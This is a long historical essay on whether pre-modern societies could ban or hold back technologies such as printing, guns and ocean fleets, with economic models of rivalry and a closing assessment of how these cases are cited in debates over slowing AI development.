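Christopher Columbus is the other standard example. In about 1484 he asked John II of Portugal to back a voyage west to Asia, and the king's advisers rejected the plan. He moved to Castile the next year and met Ferdinand and Isabella in 1486, but their experts advised against the plan too. John invited him back to Portugal in a 1488 letter, which survives, but no agreement followed. The Duke of Medinaceli, a Spanish nobleman, wrote in 1493 that Columbus had been on his way to the King of France when the duke took him in. Ferdinand and Isabella signed a contract with him in April 1492.

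Later writers embellished this story. Diamond writes that Columbus succeeded on his seventh attempt, but there is no good evidence for the first two refusals he lists, in Italy and France. Washington Irving's 1828 biography popularised the false idea that learned men opposed Columbus because they thought the Earth was flat. Their real objection was that Asia was too far away, and they were right. Columbus put Japan at less than a quarter of its real distance from the Canary Islands.

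These rulers declined to pay for a voyage west, but none of them forbade it. That is non-adoption, so Columbus, like Lee, did not escape a ban. His case does show how a project can find money where there are many patrons, even when most experts reject it for good reasons. If ten courts each had a one-in-five chance of backing a project, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would refuse it would be only about 11 per cent. In practice courts did not decide independently, because their advisers had read the same geographers. The court that paid had already turned Columbus down, so his persistence mattered as well as his freedom to leave.

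### A ban on printing that lasted six weeks

In January 1535 Francis I banned all printing in France. The French crown had been friendly to printers until then. In a 1513 edict, quoted in Books On Books' *Bookmark — Anniversary of the Book's Freedom from Taxation*, Louis XII freed them from a heavy tax and called their invention "rather divine than human".

Francis was reacting to a poster attacking the Catholic Mass. On 18 October 1534 Parisians woke to find copies all over the city, and somebody had fixed one to the door of the king's bedchamber. Its writer, Antoine Marcourt, was a Frenchman living in Neuchâtel, in what is now Switzerland, according to the blog Reformation Anglicanism (2015). The printer, Pierre de Vingle, had worked in Lyon before he too moved to Neuchâtel.

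The authorities punished the people they could reach. According to The Freelance History Writer's *The French Reformation and the Day of the Placards*, the first to die was a shoemaker's son, burnt on 13 November. A rich draper died the next day, and four more people died before the end of the month. Marcourt, who was out of reach, wrote a longer version of his argument, and copies appeared in the streets of Paris on 13 January. The king then issued his ban, which, according to *1535 in France*, closed every bookshop and carried a penalty of hanging.

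By late February Francis had suspended the ban on printing in favour of a plan to license twelve printers in Paris. Henry Baird, a nineteenth-century historian of the French Protestants, called the edict "rash and shameful". Foreign presses probably had little to do with the suspension, since France had a large printing trade of its own and the king's scholars and officials depended on it.

But foreign presses made the ban useless for its purpose. It stopped printers who obeyed French law, while Vingle, who had printed the offending poster, kept working abroad and published a French Bible for Protestant readers in June 1535. The crown could not stop production abroad, so it settled for controlling what people read. It prosecuted anyone caught with forbidden works, as *Affair of the Placards* describes, and in 1551 Henry II banned books from Geneva, by then the centre of French Protestantism.

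Rival states make a ban harder to enforce because offenders can move to one and work openly. Neuchâtel's authorities, for example, had no reason to arrest Vingle for breaking French law. Enforcement can be weak even without rival states, as the Ming court also failed to punish all its smugglers on a coast that belonged entirely to China.

### The emperor and the gunsmiths

The Holy Roman Emperor Charles V was at war with France for much of his reign and wanted to stop the gunsmiths of Nuremberg from selling arms to the French. Eltaher reports that he failed, even though Nuremberg was a free city of the Empire and owed allegiance to him alone.

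The claim is thinly documented in this form, since Eltaher gives no date, no order and no number of guns, but the politics of the Empire make it plausible. Nuremberg governed itself, its council had an interest in its craftsmen's prosperity, and the emperor had no officials in the workshops. Although he was the city's lawful ruler, he needed the cooperation of the people who profited from the trade to enforce an embargo. The Church's bans on arming Muslim states had failed in the Italian ports for much the same reason.

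### Did the scribes of Paris delay printing?

Some bans seem to have held in one place while the technology spread elsewhere. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* gives the well-known example of the scribes' guild of Paris, which it says delayed the press by twenty years. The paper cites no source for this.

The number probably comes from the gap between two dates. In an older version of the claim, the American printer and historian Daniel Berkeley Updike wrote in *Printing Types* that copyists kept the press out of Paris "for fully twenty years after the invention of printing". Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and Paris had one in 1470. The gap would measure the scribes' influence only if Paris could have had a press in 1450.

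Paris could not have had a press nearly so early. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, dates the first press outside the German-speaking lands to 1465, at Subiaco in Italy. *The war against printing*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, lists the cities that had presses within twenty years of Gutenberg's, and most were German, including Bamberg, Strasbourg, Cologne and Augsburg. Paris got its press five years after Subiaco and about six years before London.

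Two scholars at the Sorbonne, Johann Heynlin and Guillaume Fichet, invited three German printers to Paris, and in 1470 the printers published a collection of model Latin letters, according to History of Information's *Heynlin & Fichet Establish the First Press in France*. Heynlin was tired of careless copyists. Updike says in another chapter, also on C82, that the plan met considerable opposition from the associations of writers and copyists, which may well be true. He also quotes a French historian on the "frightful struggle" of the manuscript-makers against the first printers, but that struggle can only have begun after the printers arrived. Opposition from scribes might conceivably have delayed printing in Paris by a few years, but the evidence does not support the claim that it did so by twenty.

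### Local control and regional spread

England offers a much better example of a local restriction that worked. From the mid-1580s the Star Chamber, a royal court, confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge and limited the number of printers, according to a chronology of censorship hosted by Rhizome. Licensing rules followed, with interruptions, until 1695. The London printers helped enforce them, because every illegal press was a competitor. Nuremberg's gunsmiths, by contrast, would have lost a customer under Charles V's embargo.

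| Restriction | Where it applied | How long it held | Elsewhere in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbow canon, 1139 | All of Western Christendom | No ruler is known to have kept it | There was no unbound Christian ruler, and all the main powers used crossbows |
| Opposition of the Paris scribes | Paris | Five years at the very most | Printing spread through Germany and reached Italy |
| Francis I's printing ban, 1535 | France | About six weeks | Neuchâtel printed for French Protestants |
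| Charles V's embargo | Nuremberg | It failed, at an unknown date | French armies could buy guns |
| English limits on presses | England outside three cities | Over a century, with gaps | Foreign presses supplied forbidden books |

The English rules lasted longest partly because they required so little. The government wanted to know who was printing and did not try to give up books. Flemish towns had similar success with laws against shooting bows and crossbows inside their walls. Archers could still practise outside, and crossbow guilds helped defend the towns.

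England's printing rules did not keep unwelcome books out. In 1637 the government banned imports of works it considered harmful to religion or the state, probably because people were bringing them in. Suppressing such books across a whole region would have required the Dutch, the Swiss and everyone else with a press to enforce the same rules.

Within England, though, the limits did hold printing back. After Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, printers set up in Bristol, Shrewsbury and Exeter within about three years. No similar spread of presses followed Müteferrika's in Istanbul after 1727, which suggests that English provincial towns already had customers whom the law had kept printers from serving.

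## Whether central rule or the absence of rivals explains restraint

Unlike Europe, Tokugawa Japan, where restraint on a weapon lasted longest, had a single government that could give orders to the gunsmiths and no rival ready to take advantage of its old guns by attacking. Either difference could explain why the restraint lasted. To tell which one mattered, we need to look at states that had both central rule and dangerous rivals, or neither.

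### Six cases in a table

| | Strong rivals | No strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Central rule | Song China developed gunpowder weapons. The Ottomans adopted guns early. | Tokugawa Japan licensed guns and kept the matchlock. Qing China after the 1750s improved its guns little. |
| No central rule | Lords in the Japanese civil wars copied guns and armed thousands of men with them. Western European rulers kept improving theirs. | No well-documented case |

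Central rule was not enough to produce restraint, since the Song and the Ottomans both had it and neither held weapons back. Both slowdowns in the table happened where strong rivals were missing.

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, helps separate the two explanations because it faced strong rivals at first and then went decades without one. In the seventeenth century its emperors fought rebel armies in the south and Mongol enemies on the steppe, and they wanted better cannon. According to *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman 2011), they turned to Jesuit missionaries, who knew cannon founding only from books but could tell skilled Chinese craftsmen how Europeans designed and tested their guns. In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, their last strong enemy on the steppe, and faced no comparable power until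 the war with Britain that began in 1839. Their guns changed little in between. China had central rule in both periods, so central rule cannot explain the change.

Six famous cases are a small and badly chosen sample, and they don't include a region with many governments and no threats. Such a region is hard to find because independent neighbours are usually rivals. Diamond's Tasmanians, who lost their bone tools, may come closest, although groups on the island sometimes fought each other.

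Rivals also protect a technology from restraint only if it would help against them. The Ming court had dangerous enemies on the steppe when it gave up its treasure fleet, but ocean-going ships were no use against horsemen. The Ottomans fought European armies for centuries while Muslims in Istanbul printed nothing, and their lack of printed books never caused a defeat. The same state can therefore belong in the left-hand column for guns and the right-hand column for ships or printing.

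### Japan before and after unification

Japan is the closest comparison, because the people, the craft and the weapon stayed the same while the politics changed. By the traditional account, smiths were copying Portuguese guns within about two years of 1543 on the island of Tanegashima, at the temple of Negoro and in the port of Sakai. That account dates from some sixty years later, so the exact timing is uncertain, but nobody doubts that the copying was fast. Hoffman credits Japanese armies with discovering volley fire about twenty years before western Europeans, though other historians question the Japanese date. In volley fire, rows of musketeers take turns to shoot and reload, which makes up for the musket's slow rate of fire.

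Competition among the lords was fierce. After the Ōnin War ended in 1477, the old system of military governors collapsed, and provincial lords built small states of their own. Over the next century the stronger lords steadily absorbed the weaker ones, so a lord who refused guns would have been taking a serious risk.

Morillo uses this period to test whether guns produced strong governments or strong governments made guns useful. If guns came first, large infantry armies and effective administration should have developed well after guns arrived in 1543, since guns mattered little in battle for decades. He finds that the lords had begun to build stronger governments before guns arrived. His explanation is that foot soldiers can resist cavalry only if each man trusts his neighbour not to run. That trust usually comes from drill, and only a government with money and authority can gather men and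 feed them while they train.

Central rule *within* each domain therefore helped the gun to spread. A lord who could tax his villages and drill their men had more use for a thousand matchlocks than one who relied on a few mounted warriors. This counts against any theory that central rule is hostile to technology. A strong government can more easily carry out whatever its ruler wants, and while the lords were at war they wanted guns.

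Japan's warrior class had adopted guns eagerly before unification, which is good evidence against explaining the country's later restraint by its culture. But unification gave the lords a common overlord and ended their wars at the same time, so comparing the periods before and after it cannot show whether the overlord or the peace mattered more.

The end of the restraint is more informative, because central rule outlasted it. The Tokugawa were still in power, though weakening, when foreign rivals appeared and they reversed their policy on guns.

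### Hoffman's tournament

Competition does not always lead to improvement. Hoffman points out that French farmers sold their crops in competitive markets for centuries with almost no growth in productivity. Southeast Asia in the eighteenth century and Latin America in the nineteenth had military rivalries but no innovative armies. He therefore needed more than competition to explain why European rulers put so much effort into gunpowder weapons.

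Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, treats European war as a tournament, a contest in which the winner takes the prize and the loser gets nothing. Two rulers want a prize worth *P*, such as territory or glory. A ruler who competes pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and the means of paying for it. He then buys *z*ᵢ units of military effort at a cost of *c*ᵢ each. This unit cost is low for a ruler who can raise taxes without much resistance. His chance of winning is his share of the total effort, *z*ᵢ/(*z*₁ + *z*₂), so his expected gain is

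*P* · *z*ᵢ/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − *b*.

If both compete and each makes the best reply to the other, ruler *i* buys *P* · *c*ⱼ/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² units, where *j* is his opponent. Their total effort is *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). With these amounts, ruler *i*'s expected gain is *P* · *c*ⱼ²/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² − *b*. He competes only if *P* · *c*ⱼ²/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² is at least *b*.

Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10.

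| Unit costs | Effort if both compete | Expected gains if both compete | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | 15 and 15 | Both compete, with a total effort of 50 |
| 1 and 2 | 22.2 and 11.1 | 34.4 and 1.1 | Both compete, with a total effort of 33.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 18.75 and 6.25 | 46.25 and −3.75 | The weaker ruler stays out, and nobody fights |

When costs are 1 and 3, the stronger ruler pays his 10 and takes the prize unopposed. In Hoffman's theory, rulers learn by fighting. After each war the others copy the victor's weapons and tactics, so the next war starts from a higher level. Without an opponent there are no more wars, and improvement through fighting stops even though no one has banned anything. Hoffman applies this to Tokugawa Japan and to China under strong dynasties, where one contestant had beaten all the others.

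In this example, a ruler drops out when his costs exceed about 2.16 times his opponent's and returns if they fall below that. A distant naval power has high costs because it must carry its soldiers and guns across an ocean. If better ships cut its unit cost from 3 to 2, it would attack instead of staying away, even though nothing had changed in the country it attacked. This resembles Dafoe's account of Perry's arrival, in which a long period without pressure ended within a few years.

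Hoffman's model also connects central rule to the absence of rivals. The shogunate's controls on gunsmiths and lords raised the cost of preparing for war. In the model, a shogun who raises a lord's unit cost from 1 to 3 no longer has to fight him. Central rule then matters mainly because it keeps potential rivals from competing.

Nobody can observe *P*, *b* or *c* directly for a sixteenth-century ruler, and historians may be tempted to infer them from who went to war. The model also explains only part of the shogunate's restraint. A ruler without opponents has little reason to improve his guns, but the lack of opponents does not explain why the shogunate licensed farmers' guns and forbade an air gun, which it did to keep order at home.

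### What guns cost

To test whether European weapons improved unusually fast, Hoffman compared their prices with the cost of the labour, metal, wood and capital used to make them. If a cannon gets cheaper while its inputs do not, gunfounders must be getting more out of the same inputs. Economists call this growth in *total factor productivity*. In most of the pre-industrial economy, this growth was 0.1 per cent a year or less.

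| Weapon | Years | Estimated productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt handguns | 1399–1431 | 3.0% |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1%, too small to distinguish from zero |

At a growth rate of 0.6 per cent a year for 322 years, French founders would have been making almost seven times as much artillery from the same inputs by the end. Part of that gain came from switching from bronze to cheaper cast iron. In Frankfurt, metalworkers learned to make handguns with less copper, which was risky at a time when guns often exploded.

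The price records are patchy, so Hoffman checked them by comparing weapons with ordinary goods that craftsmen made in similar ways, such as spades in England and lathing nails in France. The comparison gave growth rates between 0.3 and 2.4 per cent a year, again high for the period.

Prices don't measure improvements in quality, which probably explains the poor result for French muskets. The later guns in that series were flintlocks, which were much easier to fire. Hoffman estimates that French infantry in 1600 fired 0.2 successful shots a minute per soldier, because only two in five had a gun and half the shots misfired. By 1750 every French soldier had a flintlock and the figure was two shots a minute, while Japanese gunners were still using matchlocks. The estimates are rough because they rest on assumed rates of loading and misfiring, but moderate errors would not erase a tenfold increase.

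The evidence for Asia is much thinner. In 1619 the Chinese official Xu Guangqi, who wanted the Ming army to adopt Western arms, put the price of a matchlock at 150 grams of silver. An English musket cost 76 grams at about the same time. Hoffman finds that Chinese handguns cost three to nine times as much as European ones relative to the price of food. But Xu's ordinary matchlock cost only about twice as much in silver, and the rest of the difference comes from food being cheaper in China. The highest figure comes from a gun of 1630 that may have been a special model. Hoffman says the prices may be too scanty for firm conclusions. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, a review of Hoffman's later book, Eloranta also calls his comparative data for China and other states somewhat sporadic.

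Hoffman relies more on the direction of trade. European gunfounders and officers sold their skills across Asia, while few Asian firearms experts came to Europe. After the naval battle of Lepanto, Venetian founders judged the captured Ottoman cannon too poor to reuse and melted them down with fresh metal. People in this period salvaged even the clothes of dead comrades, so the decision not to reuse the cannon suggests they really were inferior.

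Rivalry also only partly explains the Ottoman case. The Ottomans had strong enemies and plenty of practice in war, yet Hoffman judges that they were behind western Europe by the late seventeenth century at the latest. Rivalry gave the sultans good reason to keep guns and to hire foreigners who could make better ones, but it did not make the empire a leading inventor of guns.

### Rulers with enemies at home

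Rulers also consider threats other than foreign armies. Joel Mokyr has long stressed resistance from vested interests, people whose skills or income depend on an existing technique. These groups may persuade one government to protect them, as London's licensed printers did. On a divided continent, they would have to persuade every government, or the new technique would develop elsewhere and eventually compete with the old one.

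Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, doubt that economic losses are the main reason for blocking a technology, because a group powerful enough to stop an invention could instead allow it and take a share of the gains. It would refuse only if the invention also threatened its power. They cite Mokyr's observation that Britain's landowners contributed little to the Industrial Revolution but did not resist it. Industry reduced the value of their land, but the landowners kept their political power for a long time.

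In their model a new technology makes the economy α times larger. The ruler has an advantage μ over any challenger, and this becomes γμ, which is larger, if he keeps the technology out, because change unsettles the arrangements that protect him. His chance of staying in power is ½ + μ if he allows the technology and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks it, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The last term reflects his subjects' wish for a ruler who would let them have the gain. Within those limits, he allows the technology if

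α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

Suppose the technology would enlarge the economy by 10%, so α = 1.1, and blocking it would double the ruler's advantage, so γ = 2.

| Ruler's advantage, μ | Chance of survival if he allows it | Chance of survival if he blocks it | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (insecure) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Allow |
| 0.2 (fairly secure) | 70% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.80 | Block |
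| 0.5 (fully secure) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allow |

An insecure ruler allows a new technology because his subjects will probably replace him if he doesn't. A fully secure ruler allows it because it makes him richer and cannot hurt him. Only a ruler in between, who has power but could lose it, has a reason to block it. More central control therefore increases the temptation to suppress technology only up to a point, and complete control removes it.

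Acemoglu and Robinson then add a foreign enemy that is more likely to invade a backward country. Suppose that the fairly secure ruler's position at home is unchanged, but he now has a 67 per cent chance of escaping conquest with the old technology and a 73 per cent chance with the new one. Allowing the new technology is then worth about 0.56 to him and blocking it about 0.53, so he allows it instead of blocking it.

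Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence comes from the nineteenth century. Before 1848, Prussian landowners opposed factories in the east partly because they feared that industrial workers would become socialists. After that year's revolution, an alliance with the industrialists secured the landowners' position, and their opposition weakened. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary felt less secure and resisted for longer. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that such interpretations are speculative. Nobody has measured μ for any of these governments, so it is easy to infer how secure a ruler was from the same actions that his security is supposed to explain.

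The Tokugawa fit the middle row fairly well, since the lords they had beaten remained possible challengers. But guns, unlike railways, add to their owner's power without making the economy much larger, so a shogun could distrust the lords' guns even if he was sure of surviving. The model fits general-purpose technologies such as printing better, and the economists' account of Ottoman printing follows a similar logic.

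### Subjects who could leave

A neighbouring state can weaken a ruler's control without threatening to invade. Karayalcin (2005), in *Divided We Stand, United We Fall*, turns an old argument about Europe into a mathematical model. Rulers tax their subjects, who can move their wealth abroad if the taxes are too heavy. As the historian E. L. Jones wrote, badly treated Europeans could "slip away over a frontier into a more tolerant country." An emperor had a captive tax base because the frontier was too far for most merchants to reach.

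Empires also competed for subjects while they were still growing. Karayalcin notes that the early Ottoman state generally charged lower taxes than the Balkan and Middle Eastern states it later conquered. In India, taxes rose during the seventeenth century from the level the emperor Akbar had set. If the argument is right, these rulers became harsher because their subjects no longer had a rival ruler to turn to, and unification would make suppression easier even in peacetime.

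This is the best argument that central rule had its own effect on restraint. It applies mainly to civilian techniques, whose makers can choose where to live, and less to weapons that a ruler makes in his own workshops. However, Karayalcin's model covers taxes and investment and does not directly address bans. Chinese smugglers also got around the Ming court without settling under another government, so people who could not leave did not always obey.

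### Why China united and Europe did not

Europe's political division may have made restraint difficult. Diamond attributed that division to mountains, peninsulas and islands. Critics reply that China has more high ground. More than 33 per cent of its traditional farming regions lie above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested the idea by computer simulation. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Every hexagon began as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation ran in five-year steps until AD 1500.

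At each step, hexagons with more productive farmland were more likely to get into a border conflict. When two states fought, each one's chance of winning depended on its share of their combined resources, much as in Hoffman's tournament. Rugged ground and extreme temperatures made conquest less likely, and on very rugged land two wars in three ended without one. Border areas could also break away, especially from large states.

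The researchers ran the simulation 30 times, because chance affected who fought and who won. They measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region and adding the results. One state holding everything scores 1, and five equal states score 0.2. China's average passed 0.5 after about 300 steps, or around AD 500. By the end it was close to 1, while Europe's was still about 0.2.

They then removed possible causes to see which mattered. With equally productive land everywhere, the result barely changed. With no mountains, seas or climates to hinder conquest, Europe eventually united, but still later than China, because China's best farmland lies close together on one large northern plain. China lost its head start only when they removed both the obstacles and the differences in farmland. Mountains matter mostly because of their location, since Europe's separate several regions that could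 each support a state, while China's mostly lie to the south and west of the northern plain.

The simulation gets some things wrong; for example, it produces nothing like the Mongol Empire. It leaves out improvements in military technology, so it can explain why Europe had many rulers but not why they developed better guns. It also cannot show what a united government will do with a technology.

### India and the Middle East

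Other regions were divided as well as Europe. India had many competing states in the eighteenth century, and the Ottomans shared the Middle East with hostile neighbours. If division leads to better technology, these regions should have kept pace with Europe.

Hoffman argues that rivalry was common in India, but rulers found it politically difficult to raise taxes and centralise their finances. In his model, two equal rulers with unit costs of 4 still fight over a prize of 100, but their total effort is only 12.5, a quarter of what it would be if their costs were 1. Such rulers would fight wars without learning much from them. Indian armies also relied on fast cavalry, and early guns were of limited use against it. European officers and lighter field guns made gunpowder much more effective in India in the late eighteenth century.

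The objection damages the claim that competition always produces invention, but does much less harm to the claim that competition prevents renunciation, because Indian rulers did not give up guns. Gunsmiths in the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India in the seventeenth century, developed long matchlocks that were valued for accuracy and worked well until the late eighteenth century. Indian states also bought expertise. By one claim, some 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries were in India in 1565, selling weapons and teaching tactics.

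Holding back a weapon could leave a state vulnerable to its rivals. The Mamluk sultans, who ruled Egypt and Syria with an army of elite horsemen, were slow to give handguns to their best troops. The Ottomans, who had given guns to theirs, conquered the whole Mamluk state in 1516 and 1517, although historians disagree about how much the guns contributed to the victory.

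## How the old cases are used in arguments about slowing AI

People who think AI could be slowed down cite old cases of societies giving up a technology as evidence that a society can hold back a powerful one. Their opponents cite some of the same cases as evidence that restraint ruins a society or cannot last. Both sides mostly rely on popular versions of these stories, and the history often supports a weaker claim than theirs.

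### A list of 160 candidates

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that giving up the most dangerous future technologies was the only realistic protection against them. Matthijs Maas, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wanted to know whether AI could be given up, so he began listing technologies that people had delayed, abandoned or never built. In an online comment, he put the total at about 160 candidate cases and warned that many needed much more analysis. He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, though he called these ratings subjective.

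His essay for Verfassungsblog presents a sample that includes some delays that had nothing to do with governments. People wove for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed such an easy improvement. Other entries are deliberate decisions. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons that would have spread radioactive dust.

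The shuttle does not meet Maas's own definition of restraint, because people cannot decide against a technology that no one has thought of. The sample's only other pre-modern cases are the Tokugawa ban on firearms and the English ban on sawmills, and neither ban existed. The sample therefore has no pre-modern case of a ruler successfully forbidding a technology.

This barely weakens Maas's argument, which rests mainly on twentieth-century cases. A more serious objection is that many of the technologies on his list did not work well enough to be worth having. Maas says that electric cars lost ground in the early 1900s because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. But the batteries of the time gave electric cars a short range, which made them impractical for touring. High costs helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Dropping a technology because it works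 badly or costs too much takes no restraint, so such cases cannot show whether a government could resist one that works.

Maas anticipates this objection, arguing that people looking back tend to assume that an abandoned technology was never viable, and that states would have raced for it if it had been. He concedes that cost or doubts about viability seem to explain some cases, and attributes others to political instability or infighting. Real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure mattered in "a few cases". Only those few bear on AI, and readers can't tell from the total of 160 how many there are.

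Nuclear weapons are his best answer, because everyone knew they worked. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or started. However, some of these states were protected by a nuclear-armed ally, so they could do without a bomb of their own. Tokugawa Japan's safety from invasion had a similar effect.

Maas thinks the historical record should make people less pessimistic about restraint, but that it offers no blueprint. AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as control by a single institution. He recommends restraint as a backup strategy in case AI proves too dangerous to develop.

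### A stricter test

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a much narrower definition. It counts only cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but chose not to pursue it because it would harm other people. This excludes technologies that did not work and restraint by rulers who were only protecting themselves.

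Few of the pre-modern cases pass.

| Case | Did someone who stood to gain hold back? | Was harm to others the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa firearms | Partly; the shogunate ordered fewer guns but never stopped | No, it wanted order and weak rivals |
| Ming treasure fleet | Yes, though the profit is uncertain | No, officials objected to the cost and to the eunuchs' power |
| Ming ban on private seafaring | No, smugglers carried on | Partly; pirates hurt coastal people, but the court also wanted control of trade |
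| Ottoman printing in Arabic script | Doubtful, because few people wanted printed books | Unknown |
| Crossbow canon of 1139 | No ruler is known to have done so | Probably |
| Vespasian's column-moving device | Yes | Yes, according to Suetonius |

Only Vespasian, who wanted to keep the poor in work, clearly meets both conditions of the strict definition. The evidence for this is a single anecdote, and he would also have had a selfish reason if he feared hungry crowds. His case is very small, since he turned down one device and banned nothing.

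AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* does not mention guns in Japan, Ming ships or Ottoman printing, even among the cases the group considers plausible but has not investigated. The three cases it has investigated are all modern: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming), nuclear power, and challenge trials, in which researchers test a vaccine by infecting volunteers on purpose.

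According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount, and challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But AI Impacts is unsure how strong anyone's incentive was to pursue these technologies. Earlier vaccines would have greatly benefited society but might have earned Pfizer little extra. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. The pre-modern cases mostly have the opposite weakness, since a shogun or an emperor could benefit personally from a weapon or a fleet but had selfish reasons for limiting it.

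The group's main finding is that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when backed by enforceable regulation. Pre-modern rulers seldom had both. The Church had a norm against crossbows but could not enforce it, while the Ming court punished smuggling harshly but had little support on the coast.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a compatible view from a wider range of bans. In *Differential Technology Development*, he calls the Ming sea bans and the Ottoman printing ban "highly debatable" examples, though he notes that people often cite them as successes. His date of 1423 for the Ottoman ban must be a slip, since Gutenberg had not yet built his press. From better-documented modern examples, he concludes that bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when the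 same body decides on the ban and enforces it.

The end of the treasure fleet fits all three of Sandberg's conditions, but the ban on private junks fits none of them well. Because no ban he examined was fully effective, he puts more hope in speeding up technologies that make other technologies safer than in stopping dangerous ones.

### Printing and treasure ships as warnings

People who fear that governments will regulate AI too heavily often tell the story of the Ottoman printing ban. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told it at a business conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023. In his version, reported in *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023), calligraphers asked the sultan to protect their jobs, and religious scholars warned of fake Qur'ans. The sultan's advisers then proposed to ban the press, see what happened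 to other societies, and reconsider.

Al Olama compared these fears to present worries about unemployment, misinformation and the unknown. He still wanted governments to respond to AI by taking a moderate approach, retraining workers and letting older ones retire early.

Four months later Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the story in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. "The Ottoman Empire banned the printing press for 200 years," he said (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He added that the ban covered only Arabic, and that he had learned about the calligraphers from Al Olama. He then asked whose jobs a ban on AI would protect.

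Schwartz found no decree that banned printing, and nobody has produced a record of the advice that Al Olama described. LeCun's version is closer to the evidence, which suggests a restriction on Arabic type. The claim about the calligraphers is harder to defend, because so few books appeared once a sultan allowed Muslims to print. At most, the story shows that a useful technology can spread slowly because few people want to buy it, which is not a reason to avoid regulation.

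LeCun was still using the comparison in 2026, when he had left Meta and was promoting a project to build a shared open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he compared limiting access to AI on security grounds to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He called it "medieval obscurantism". At a Paris trade fair, he accused companies such as Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal and again brought up the Church and the Ottomans, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

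TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that LeCun also compared a ban on printing to the American government's decision to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. That was an export ban, whereas the sultan in LeCun's story wanted his own subjects to do without printing. The Byzantine emperors' efforts to keep Greek fire from foreigners would be a closer match.

LeCun's broader argument, which doesn't depend on the Ottoman case, is that printing made people better informed and was worth having even though it led to two centuries of religious conflict in Europe. Most people would agree. He also thinks his opponents greatly exaggerate the danger that AI could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, but the history of printing cannot show who is right about that.

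An essay by the website Human Progress makes similar use of the Ming voyages. It responds to a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. The essay blames the Ming for an "anti-modern revolution" in which they restricted private trade and burned Zheng He's fleet, leaving China behind Europe for centuries. It warns that an AI pause could likewise set the United States back by decades.

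Several of the essay's details are wrong. The Ming chronicle describes officials breaking up or converting ships, not burning them, and private shipping survived the ban. The essay also quotes a writer who says that a futurist in the early fifteenth century would have bet on China. By then the Ming had ruled for more than thirty years and had banned private seafaring for nearly as long, so China still looked like the best bet a generation after the start of the policy that supposedly ruined it.

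Another problem with the comparison is that the Ming ban lasted 196 years, while the proposed pause was for six months. A short pause might still do harm, for instance by delaying medical advances, but a ban almost four hundred times as long is poor evidence of how much harm it would do.

### The essay from Mechanize

The opposite argument against restraint is that it cannot work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

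The essay first cites inventions that different people made independently at about the same time, such as the method of smelting aluminium that an American and a Frenchman each found in 1886. It then turns to societies that had no contact. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than ten thousand years, yet they too had irrigation, cities on street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. The essay concludes that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies sooner or later find it.

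They accept that governments have held back some technologies, but attribute this to how little those governments had to give up. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas, and human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They argue that the real test is a technology with a large advantage and no good substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They expect attempts to forgo such a technology to fail, although delay may be possible. Dafoe's theory predicts something similar, but he allows societies much more freedom when they face no pressure from competitors.

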